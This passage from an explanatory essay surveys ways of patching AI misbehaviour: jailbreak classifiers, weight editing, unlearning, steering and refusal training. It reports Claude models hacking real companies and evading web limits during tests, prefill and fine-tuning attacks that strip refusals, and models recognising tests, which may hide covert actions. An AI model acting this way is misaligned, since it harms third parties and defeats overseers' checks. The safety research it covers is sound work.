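| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 test queries | 0.073% |
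| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

(The older pair refused less traffic here than in 2025, when Anthropic had set its thresholds differently.)

The final version adds roughly 1% to the cost of running a model, according to Anthropic. An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on it produced no universal jailbreak.

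The drop in cost is better established than the gain in protection. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries. If discoveries were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Expert testers outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

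Even so, this is a strong case for filters. A root-cause fix is hard to define here, because Claude should help with chemistry homework and some of the same knowledge is dangerous in other hands. The developer can describe the forbidden content in words and revise the description when a new attack appears. Making an attack slow and difficult also helps a lot against an amateur who needs many correct answers in a row. Sycophancy would be harder to filter, because a flattering answer contains no particular forbidden content, and whether it is flattery may depend on how good the user's idea is.

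### Two older patches

Input and output patches can also become a permanent substitute for a repair. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, where they argue that researchers should study how training produces unwanted behaviour instead of only correcting it afterwards.

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 mostly produced white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model's underlying bias remained.

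Google Photos mislabelled Black people as apes. After years of failed attempts to fix this, Google disabled the recognition of primates altogether. This patch reliably prevents the offensive label, but it also stops users from searching for their photos of gorillas.

Biderman and colleagues wrote that Google Photos still cannot recognise gorillas, more than a decade after the original error. They cited a 2023 report by Grant and Hill, so Google may have changed this since. Their sources on DALL-E 2 date from 2022, and OpenAI has since moved on to newer image generators. The DALL-E 2 patch is not evidence of how biased the newer generators would be without a patch.

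Anyone could find the gap in Google's patch by searching for a gorilla. The words OpenAI added to prompts were more misleading, because a user who saw a varied set of CEOs could easily have concluded that OpenAI had fixed the model.

### When a patch stops covering the behaviour

An instruction or filter works only where the developer has installed it. The goblin line in Codex's system prompt has no effect when someone uses the same model through a different product. Instructions and filters may also work less well in some languages. Biderman and colleagues pointed to research in which safety training failed when people asked questions in languages with little training data. A filter could easily have the same gap, so translating its training examples, as Sharma and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution.

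Giving a model new tools is a bigger change. Sharma and colleagues tested their filters on a chatbot with a fixed list of questions and left open how well they would work elsewhere. An agent that can run commands might do damage without writing a sentence that such a filter would flag. The connection between filter and model can also fail. During the reward programme, a software error that at first looked like a universal jailbreak let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

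Developers sometimes switch the filter off, as Anthropic did to measure how well its models could hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running without these safeguards as standard for such tests. The company's earlier report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), acknowledged that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

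Claude models hacked three companies while searching for a piece of secret data hidden in a test exercise. Containment had failed because a misunderstanding with an outside testing company left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026. It said the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in the first three cases.

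The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately enabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These cases are imperfect evidence of what the filters had been hiding. In Anthropic's own tests, the prompt told the models that they had no internet access, so they mostly treated real computers as part of the exercise. The differences between models are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. The usual filters would have ended both attacks early, and Anthropic might never have seen this difference. Developers occasionally need to run models without filters, because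 otherwise they cannot tell whether a later model still depends on them.

### Cutting off the internet

A developer who runs a model without filters can still limit what the model can reach. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies. It also suspended live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The UK institute also no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

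The suspension contains the behaviour but does even less to change it than a filter does. In an offline test Claude might still fill in the form, but no real office would receive it. In terms of safety debt, exposure drops immediately but the principal is unchanged. The suspension gives Anthropic time to find out why Claude does these things, but it makes tests less realistic, since an offline test cannot fully show how a model behaves on real websites. It also does not cover ordinary internal use, where some of the unintended actions took place.

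Anthropic has a filter that blocks escapes from tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the filter also checks for unexpected internet access, and when it detects a problem, it stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A developer can therefore leave off the filters that would spoil a test and still keep one that blocks escapes.

Partial restrictions have a poor record here. One of the actions Anthropic disclosed in October was Claude's use of link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. That is a good reason to cut the internet connection completely until someone has found the cause.

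## Editing weights and steering activations

An edit to a model's weights is copied along with the model, unlike an instruction or a filter. Researchers have mostly used model editing to change factual answers, because it is easy to check whether an answer has changed. The same mathematics applies to edits meant to stop bad behaviour.

### How ROME edits a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which many later methods build on, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then ran the same prompts with noise added to the subject's name, which made the right answer, here "Seattle", less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring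 one activation vector at a time, to see which ones made the right answer likely again.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. Most of that gain came from the middle layers' feed-forward parts, which process each token separately.

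Meng and colleagues treated a weight matrix *W* in such a layer as a memory. The vector that enters it, the *key* *k*, represents the subject. The vector that comes out, the *value* *Wk*, carries information about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It runs the model on "Space Needle" after about 50 short random lead-ins and averages the keys, which gives *k*∗.
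2. It searches for a value *v*∗ that makes the model answer "Paris", but barely changes how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes *W* so that *k*∗ produces *v*∗, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ

where

*Λ* = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

- *W* is the matrix before the edit, and *Ŵ* is the matrix after it.
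- *k*∗ is the chosen key, and *v*∗ is its new value.
- *C* is the (uncentred) covariance of the keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. It records which directions keys usually point in, and *C*⁻¹ is its inverse.
- *Λ* is the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled so that the edit makes up exactly that difference.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name.

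The side effects are easiest to see when *C* is the identity matrix and every key has length 1. The formula then shrinks to

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗)*k*∗ᵀ

and any other key *k* now produces

*Ŵk* = *Wk* + (*k*∗ · *k*)(*v*∗ − *Wk*∗)

A key at right angles to *k*∗ has a dot product of 0, so its value stays the same, but a key with a dot product of 0.6 has its value shifted by 0.6 of the edit. If that second key belongs to another Seattle landmark, the model might start placing that landmark in Paris too.

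The covariance is meant to reduce this problem. Suppose *k*∗ is (0.6, 0.8) and the other key is (1, 0), so their dot product is again 0.6. If keys in ordinary text are much larger in the first direction, with a covariance of 9 there and 1 in the second, the formula makes the edit mostly through the second direction. The other key's value then shifts by about 0.1 of the edit.

This protects only the kinds of text that went into *C*. *Moir* (2026) tested this with AlphaEdit, a later method that confines its changes to directions the sampled keys hardly use. When *C* came from Wikipedia, editing the model Qwen3 made its mathematics and coding scores fall to nearly zero. With a different *C*, both scores stayed close to their original levels. Two other models did well with either *C*, so a developer who tested only on one of them could easily miss the problem.

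### When edits pile up

ROME changed 99.8% of the facts in a standard test of single edits on GPT-2 XL. A deployed model would need many edits, and their small side effects can add up. Suppose 1,000 equally large edits each shift the same unrelated value by 1% of the size of one edit. The total shift is about 0.3 times the size of one edit if the directions are random, because the shifts mostly cancel, but ten times if they all point the same way.

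MEMIT (2023) extended ROME to thousands of edits in a single calculation, and AlphaEdit followed. Both struggle when edits arrive one after another, as they would in practice. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Both methods failed after about 2,000 edits. The model lost the edited facts and much of its ability to tell whether a sentence was positive or negative. Making all 10,000 edits in one batch still worked.

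How far the weights can drift explains this. Liu and colleagues proved that in the worst case, the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits if the method ignores earlier edits. It grows only with the logarithm of that number if the method protects earlier edits, and it stays below a fixed limit if the method solves for all the edits together. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that repeated edits also distort the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly, and the model's general abilities depend on those directions.

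Liu and colleagues then derived a way to add edits one by one and get the same weights as a single batch. The method keeps a running record of all the keys and measures every edit against the original weights. The match is exact only if edits to one layer do not change what the next edited layer has to do. On Qwen3-8B, 91.3% of 10,000 edits succeeded, and the model scored 70.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, down from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. But it gave the new answer to only 49% of rephrased questions, which would be a serious weakness in a safety patch because users word the same question differently.

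Another group of editors can now handle far more edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that these editors share a step. For each edit, the editor calculates the direction in which a layer's output should move, subtracts the running average of all such directions so far, and divides by their spread. This removes the part that the edits share, which would otherwise add up. Ma and colleagues refined one of these editors, UltraEdit, into StableEdit and compared it with older methods.

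| Editor | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 36.8% | 27.2% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 0.0% | 86.1% | 50.2% |
| UltraEdit | 85.3% | 90.1% | 78.0% |
| StableEdit | 87.4% | 90.6% | 82.1% |

The table gives the share of edited answers that each model got right after 20,000 edits from one dataset. AlphaEdit scored 86.1% on Llama-3-8B, but only 6.4% on the same model with another dataset. StableEdit was much steadier. After it made 500,000 edits from a third dataset, Llama-3-8B got 72% of the edited answers right, up from 25% before editing. Ma and colleagues' longest run had 2 million edits.

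They also found that early edits helped later ones. When they skipped the first half of a sequence, the second half went worse because the running averages had less data behind them. This is a useful counterexample to the debt metaphor. With the older editors, each patch made the next one harder, much like interest building up, but that doesn't have to happen with these editors, at least for factual edits.

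Plain fine-tuning also works better than its reputation suggested. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used it to make 100,000 edits without the model losing its general abilities. Earlier attempts had trained on each fact until the model got it right, then moved on to the next. Yang and colleagues returned to the usual practice of making repeated passes through all the facts.

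### What the usual tests missed

A high success rate on editing tests may be a poor guide to how an edited model behaves in use. These tests traditionally gave the model the correct preceding words as it predicted each next word, so an early mistake could not lead to others, and stopped it once it reached the right length. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, let edited models write their own answers and decide when to stop. Single edits to Llama-2-7B then succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier papers. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, but then kept repeating his name. After 1,000 edits in sequence, the average success rate across six methods and three models was about 9%.

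An edit can also make a model link a name to an answer regardless of the rest of the sentence. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used nine methods to make 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but they tended to give the same answer after "is not". On the dataset that includes this edit, MEMIT, one of the nine methods, produced the new answer for 98% of the normal sentences and 69% of the negated ones.

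Results varied widely across the four datasets. On one, the model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to only 6% of the negated sentences, though fewer of the edits had worked there to begin with. An unedited model might also complete some negated sentences with whatever it associates with the name, so editing may not account for the full 69%. However, a different test supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues asked an edited Qwen2.5-7B whether the new facts were true or false. It had reproduced 93% of MEMIT's edits on the first dataset but judged only 37% of them correctly, which is worse than chance.

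Editing a model's weights can damage how it handles facts that were not edited. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, and the model's MMLU score fell only slightly, from 62.8% to 60.5%. Anand also tested the model on unedited facts, giving it one correct document, one outdated document and one deliberately misleading document. On this test, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4%. Ordinary searches would rarely return such a difficult mix, so the drop in normal use would probably be smaller.

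Anand also found that in three of his five combinations of model and editor, the edited model did no better on MMLU than guessing, even though every edit passed the standard test. According to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), 100 successive edits reduced reasoning models' accuracy to nearly zero with most methods, although AlphaEdit held up relatively well. *CRANE* (2026) found that standard tests miss failed edits in models that reason about images and text, because the tests check only the final answer, not the reasoning.

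Much of this evidence concerns MEMIT and other editors of its generation. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer editor that has done better under realistic conditions, including letting the model write complete answers by itself. The method first measures which weight changes would harm performance on a reference set of tasks, then makes the edit using only the harmless ones. General abilities fell by less than 1% on average, and 3,000 edits took six minutes on one graphics processor. Like ROME's covariance, the method can protect only what its reference set covers.

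Even a good edit may not survive the next round of training. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned edited models on unrelated tasks in 254 configurations. In one of the worst cases, AlphaEdit had added 93% of 1,000 facts to Llama-2-7B, but only 50% remained after fine-tuning with LoRA. But GPT-J kept nearly all of its 1,000 edits when the researchers fine-tuned all of its weights. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that edits fade because they are stored in one or a few layers, whereas pretraining spreads knowledge across many. A developer who relies on edits would therefore need to check them after every update and possibly redo them.

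### Unlearning

*Unlearning* methods aim to remove knowledge from a model after training, such as private data or information that would help someone build a weapon. *SoK* (2025), a review of these methods, distinguishes between trying to remove the knowledge and only trying to keep the model from revealing it. Full removal might require changing every weight, and even then it is hard to guarantee, so the review calls suppression the more pragmatic choice.

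It is difficult to tell the two apart by asking questions, since a model that hides a fact gives the same answers as one that never learned it. Researchers therefore retrain the model briefly and see what returns. One version of the test works like this:

1. Apply the unlearning method to a set of unrelated facts, and check that the model can no longer answer questions about them.
2. Retrain the model for a short time on half of those facts.
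3. Ask about the other half.

Retraining on the first half of the facts could not have taught the model the second half. As an invented example, suppose the model scored 70% on a four-option test before unlearning and 26% afterwards, and brief retraining on the first half brought its score on the second half back up to 65%. The knowledge must still have been in the weights, because a model that had lost it would stay near 25%, the score expected from guessing.

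Many unlearning methods do badly when researchers retrain the model to recover the removed knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traced this weakness to the dominant components of a model's activations, the directions in which they vary most. Existing methods mostly change these components, and retraining easily reverses the changes. A new method that works on the minor components let much less knowledge return in tests that included hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

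*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) looked inside the models instead, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. Most of the approximate unlearning methods left the information recoverable in the middle layers, even when it seemed to be gone judging by the outputs.

According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), suppressing a model's dangerous knowledge can hold against people who only send it ordinary prompts. Someone with a copy of the weights can retrain them, however. Only true forgetting would stop that person, and the survey describes it as an open challenge. Suppression plus a good filter may be enough for a company that keeps its weights private, but a company that publishes them has a much stronger reason to filter dangerous material out before pretraining.

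### How steering works

To steer a model, the developer's software replaces the activation vector *h* at a chosen layer with

*h* + *αv*

The vector *v* is the average activation on one set of examples minus the average on another. If the first set contains flattering answers and the second contains candid ones, *v* points towards flattery. The number *α* sets the strength and direction of the push, so a negative *α* makes the answers more candid.

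The side effects come from a dot product, as they do in ROME. Suppose the model is more likely to refuse a request the further its activations point along some direction *r*. Steering changes that quantity by

*α*(*v* · *r*)

If *v* and *r* are at right angles, refusals don't change. In practice, models pack many concepts into the same activations, so the directions often overlap. A vector meant to reduce flattery may also change how often the model refuses, and stronger steering increases this effect.

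Steering usually improves a model's behaviour without fully correcting it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.3-70B was deliberately made misaligned by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 0% to 40.7%. Two ways of steering the model towards honesty reduced this to 24.2% and 20.8%. They also raised its score on a separate honesty test from 46% to 79% and 75%, respectively, compared with 56% before the fine-tuning. Developers who checked only the honesty test would have concluded that the repair was complete, even though more than a fifth of the answers to the unrelated questions were still misaligned.

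*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports tests of steering on agents that work with images and text. Steering lowered their harm score from 70.7 to about 55, but further fine-tuning on harmless examples lowered it more. Steering too strongly at some layers disrupted the output without suppressing the behaviour any further, so the layer and strength had to be chosen carefully.

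Steering has harmful side effects even when it works. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) notes that adding a vector pushes activations outside the range they had in training, which harms the model's fluency and general abilities.

The effect on safety is a bigger concern because developers may not think to look for it. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for a range of behaviours and found that they consistently changed how easily jailbreaks succeeded. The change was greater in larger models within the Qwen family. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that even vectors learned from harmless examples, such as vectors meant to make a model format its answers correctly, could substantially weaken the model's refusals. A developer who uses steering to fix one problem should therefore repeat the safety tests for all the others.

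Some of the safety lost to steering looks avoidable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* describes training a second direction to capture the part of a steering vector that reduces safety. With that part removed, the vector preserved the model's safety and still had most of its intended effect. But the method helps only with harms that somebody has thought to measure.

### Steering during training

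In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced *persona vectors*, which are steering vectors for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract one from a plain description of the trait. A developer can then subtract the vector from a finished model to suppress the trait. The Anthropic researchers also tried adding the vector during training.

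Steering a model towards flattery during fine-tuning, by adding a flattery vector *v* to its activations, can make it less flattering afterwards. Suppose some of the fine-tuning examples contain flattering answers. Training would normally reproduce them by adjusting the weights until the activations had moved some distance along *v*. If the developer's software supplies that movement, the model already fits the flattering part of the examples, so training should change the weights little in that direction. The developer removes the vector after training, which should leave the model without the flattery but with whatever else the examples taught it.

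| | Steering a finished model | Steering during training |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the push | Away from the trait | Towards the trait |
| Vector needed in the product? | Yes, for as long as the patch is in place | No |
| When the developer must know about the trait | Any time, even after release | Before fine-tuning |
| How to undo it | Stop adding the vector | Go back to a saved copy, or train again |
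| What remains if the vector goes | The trait, in the weights | Less of the trait, if the method worked |

Steering during training is closer to a root-cause fix, because the finished model can stay free of the trait without a patch. But the flattering examples are still in the data, so the flattery will probably return if the developer trains the next model on them without the vector. Removing those examples would be safer when someone can find them all. Steering is more attractive when the same examples also teach something valuable, or when the flattery is spread so thinly that no single answer stands out.

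*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) later sought the same effect with a simpler method, replacing the vector with a written instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour during training, so the developer doesn't have to work on the model's internals. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained this way can behave well in standard tests and badly when a prompt contains cues resembling the original training examples. Its experiments did not include steering, but both methods give the model a separate explanation for the bad examples, so it would be sensible to check steered models for the same weakness.

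### Suitable jobs for edits and vectors

A good candidate for an edit is an isolated fact that has changed and could hurt someone if the model gets it wrong, such as the phone number of a crisis line. The developer can check the new answer by wording the question in many ways, and can test for side effects on only similar facts and a few general benchmarks. There may be no deeper cause to fix, because the number was correct when the developer collected the training data. The developer can leave the patch out of the next model, as long as that model is trained on newer data.

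Such an edit is also easy to reverse. A ROME edit adds a single matrix to the weights, so subtracting that matrix restores the originals. The edit leaves a recognisable pattern in the weights, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) used to identify the edited layer. Reversing an edit after a long sequence of them is more complicated, because many editors calculate each edit from weights that earlier edits have already changed. It is then better to return to a saved copy and apply the edits still wanted in one batch.

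Behaviours are rarely as narrow as a single fact. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) compared activations under pairs of instructions and rescaled the 4% of weights in each matrix that seemed most responsible for complying with the undesirable ones. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B gave a false answer despite a system prompt that asked for honesty, but answered truthfully after the edit. The method is promising as a patch, but 4% of a model with 8 billion weights could be as many as 320 million, which leaves far more room for side effects than editing a single fact does.

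Steering suits temporary corrections because the developer can adjust its strength or switch it off immediately. The developer can also measure its good and bad effects directly by running the same prompts with and without the steering vector. If a chatbot turns out to be sycophantic on a Sunday night, mild steering towards candour might help until the developer rolls the model back on Monday, provided that someone has already prepared and tested the vector.

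Both techniques may be more valuable for diagnosis than for repair. ROME began as a way to find where a model recalls facts, and that result does not depend on whether edits hold up in practice. A developer can also use a persona vector to measure how strongly a trait is present, by calculating *h* · *v* instead of adding *v* to the activations. This leaves the model unchanged. Repeating the measurement on copies saved during training would show roughly when the trait appeared, which narrows the search for its cause to the data and rewards in use at the time. The experiment with the spoiled Llama model suggests that a vector can still work after the model changes, since one taken from the healthy model still pointed towards honesty in the spoiled one.

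## Training a model out of a behaviour

A developer can train a model out of a behaviour without knowing which weights to edit. Fine-tuning on good answers, or withholding reward for bad behaviour, adjusts whichever weights make the wanted answers more likely. Training can also change a whole class of behaviour instead of a single fact. But it only scores what the model writes. Two models can write the same good answers for different reasons, and one of them may misbehave when the setting changes.

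### Safety in the first few words

Much safety fine-tuning uses examples in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant refuses. Refusals usually start the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained Meta model, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of a model's safety depends on these openings.

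The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers wrote "I apologize, but I cannot" at the start of each answer and let the model continue, the rate dropped to 2.1%. With the same opening, the rate for the base version of Gemma-7B, a Google model, fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining text contains plenty of refusals, so even a base model can finish one properly. Safety training can therefore take an easy shortcut by making a few opening words more likely and leaving the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

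Safety training seems to act mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. When Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers, the two differed far more on those tokens than on later ones.

To see why this is a weakness, let *x* be the request, *h* a harmful answer and *h*₁ its first token. Then

*p*(*h* | *x*) = *p*(*h*₁ | *x*) × *p*(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁)

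Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.5, and the rest has a probability of 0.9 once that token is in place. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.45. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.0009 and the model looks very safe. But anyone who can supply the first token still gets the rest with a probability of 0.9.

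Some services let users write the start of the model's answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

Ordinary training has little chance of correcting this. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would come next.

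Qi and colleagues therefore constructed such examples from 256 harmful requests. They trained the model to refuse these requests, half the time after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The refusals then held up much better.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
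| Adding a specially optimised string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying how the software samples tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little of its usefulness. Its answers to ordinary instructions beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

Other researchers have since found more ways to make refusals last. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed harmful answers about three times as strongly as a standard method, added up over the whole answer. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's activations still carry a strong signal that an answer is harmful long after it has begun. The signal becomes clear when software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and a developer can use the signal to bring the refusal back. So the shallowness is mostly in how the model uses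 this information, and it looks fixable. Llama-2 and the first Gemma are also old by now, and newer models may have had deeper training.

### The pull of pretraining

Further training can also remove a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. Fine-tuning the model instead on harmless data, to summarise conversations, still raised the rate to 23.4%, although the same data hardly affected Gemma.

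Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offered a general explanation. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it well, so they measured how well a model fits a dataset by how far it can compress it. Under certain assumptions, they proved that when a developer trains the model on a little new data, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

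*N*₁ × Δ₁ = *N*₂ × Δ₂

Here *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of the pretraining data and the safety data, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are how much the model's fit to each worsens. Ji and colleagues compared this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force acts on both and the weaker one stretches further. If there were 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the new training would damage the fit to the safety data 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

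They looked for this pull in two experiments. In one, they fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training a later copy to match an earlier one gave a lower training loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts its examples) than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes substantial, such as 0.159 against 0.202, and once almost nothing, at 0.1719 against 0.1721. Pretraining may not explain all of this, because a later copy has already been through the earlier copy's state, which might make that state easier to return to.

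The other experiment casts more doubt on solving the problem with more safety data. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster before levelling off. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

These models had at most 13 billion weights, and Ji and colleagues did not follow the effect through the whole of training, from pretraining onwards. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), a later paper, suggests that the pull varies a lot between examples. It is strongest for examples whose fine-tuning target differs most from what the safety-trained model would have predicted, so leaving those out might prevent much of the damage.

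A company that runs the fine-tuning for its customers can also protect the refusals themselves. Qi and colleagues changed the training objective so that the probabilities of the first five tokens could not change much. After training on the 100 harmful examples, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. The model still learned to summarise conversations almost as well as it did with the ordinary objective. None of this helps once a company has published the weights, because anyone who downloads them can use the ordinary objective.

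### Cheap repairs

A model's safety is easy to restore as well as easy to lose. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues made several models unsafe with harmful fine-tuning, then trained them on a single safe example in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines.

| Model | Attacks succeeding at first | After 100 harmful examples | After one safe example |
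|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair took one or two minutes on a graphics processor and hardly affected what the models had learned from harmless fine-tuning. It still worked after 1,000 harmful examples. It also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, though with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. Using more safe examples barely improved the open models' safety and made them worse at their tasks.

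One example is enough because different refusals change the weights in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues split the weight change from training on a safe example into separate directions. The 20 strongest directions accounted for 86% to 95% of that change, depending on the model, and the strongest were nearly opposite to the changes from training on harmful examples. A general refusal worked best as the example. With one about malware, 16.4% of attacks on Llama-2 still succeeded.

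Training on a single refusal probably reactivates something that the harmful fine-tuning had suppressed but not erased, since one refusal can't teach a model what fraud is or which chemicals are dangerous. This fits well with the finding that safety training is shallow, because a small change can be enough to remove refusals and to restore them. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested direct requests, so a restored model might still fail if someone wrote the first few words of its answer.

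In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, to make Llama-3.1-8B more resistant to jailbreaks. Training on about 4,000 jailbreak attempts and safe replies reduced the jailbreak success rate from 18.3% to 0.45% on one test. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.5% to 53.5%. Training all the weights on the same examples stopped more jailbreaks, but the MMLU score fell to 9.3%, and models trained that way often refused harmless requests.

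Mou and colleagues also added the jailbreaks in three batches, as a developer would when new attacks keep turning up. The attack success rate fell to 10.8%, then 5.75%, then 1.5%, and general abilities changed little. This worked much better than the learned prefixes, which interfered with one another, and it suggests that patches don't necessarily get harder to add as they accumulate.

Refusal training is effective and takes few resources, so a company that offers fine-tuning could reapply it after every customer's job. It is still a patch, because the behaviour returns after fairly ordinary changes in the setting.

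### Training against covert actions

It is harder to tell whether training has removed a behaviour that a model hides than whether the model has refused a request, which anyone can see by reading the answer. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported an attempt to train OpenAI's models out of *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught the models written principles against such conduct and trained them to reason about them before acting. The rate of covert actions by the model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 tests unlike the training.

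But o3 could often tell that it was being tested, and it sometimes said so in its written reasoning. OpenAI and Apollo found that recognising a test made covert actions less common, and failing to recognise one made them more common. They could not rule out that test recognition explained part of the improvement.

How much test recognition matters depends on how many tests the trained model recognised. As an invented example, suppose it recognised 75% of them and never misbehaved in those. An overall rate of 0.4% would then mean it misbehaved in 1.6% of the rest, which is still a large improvement on 13%. If it recognised 95% of the tests, the rate in the rest would be 8%, and most of the improvement might vanish in real use.

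### Models that recognise tests

Research in 2026 has made this problem look more common but less uniform. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple formula applied to the activations could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. Given one prompt of each kind, the formula would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models use it.

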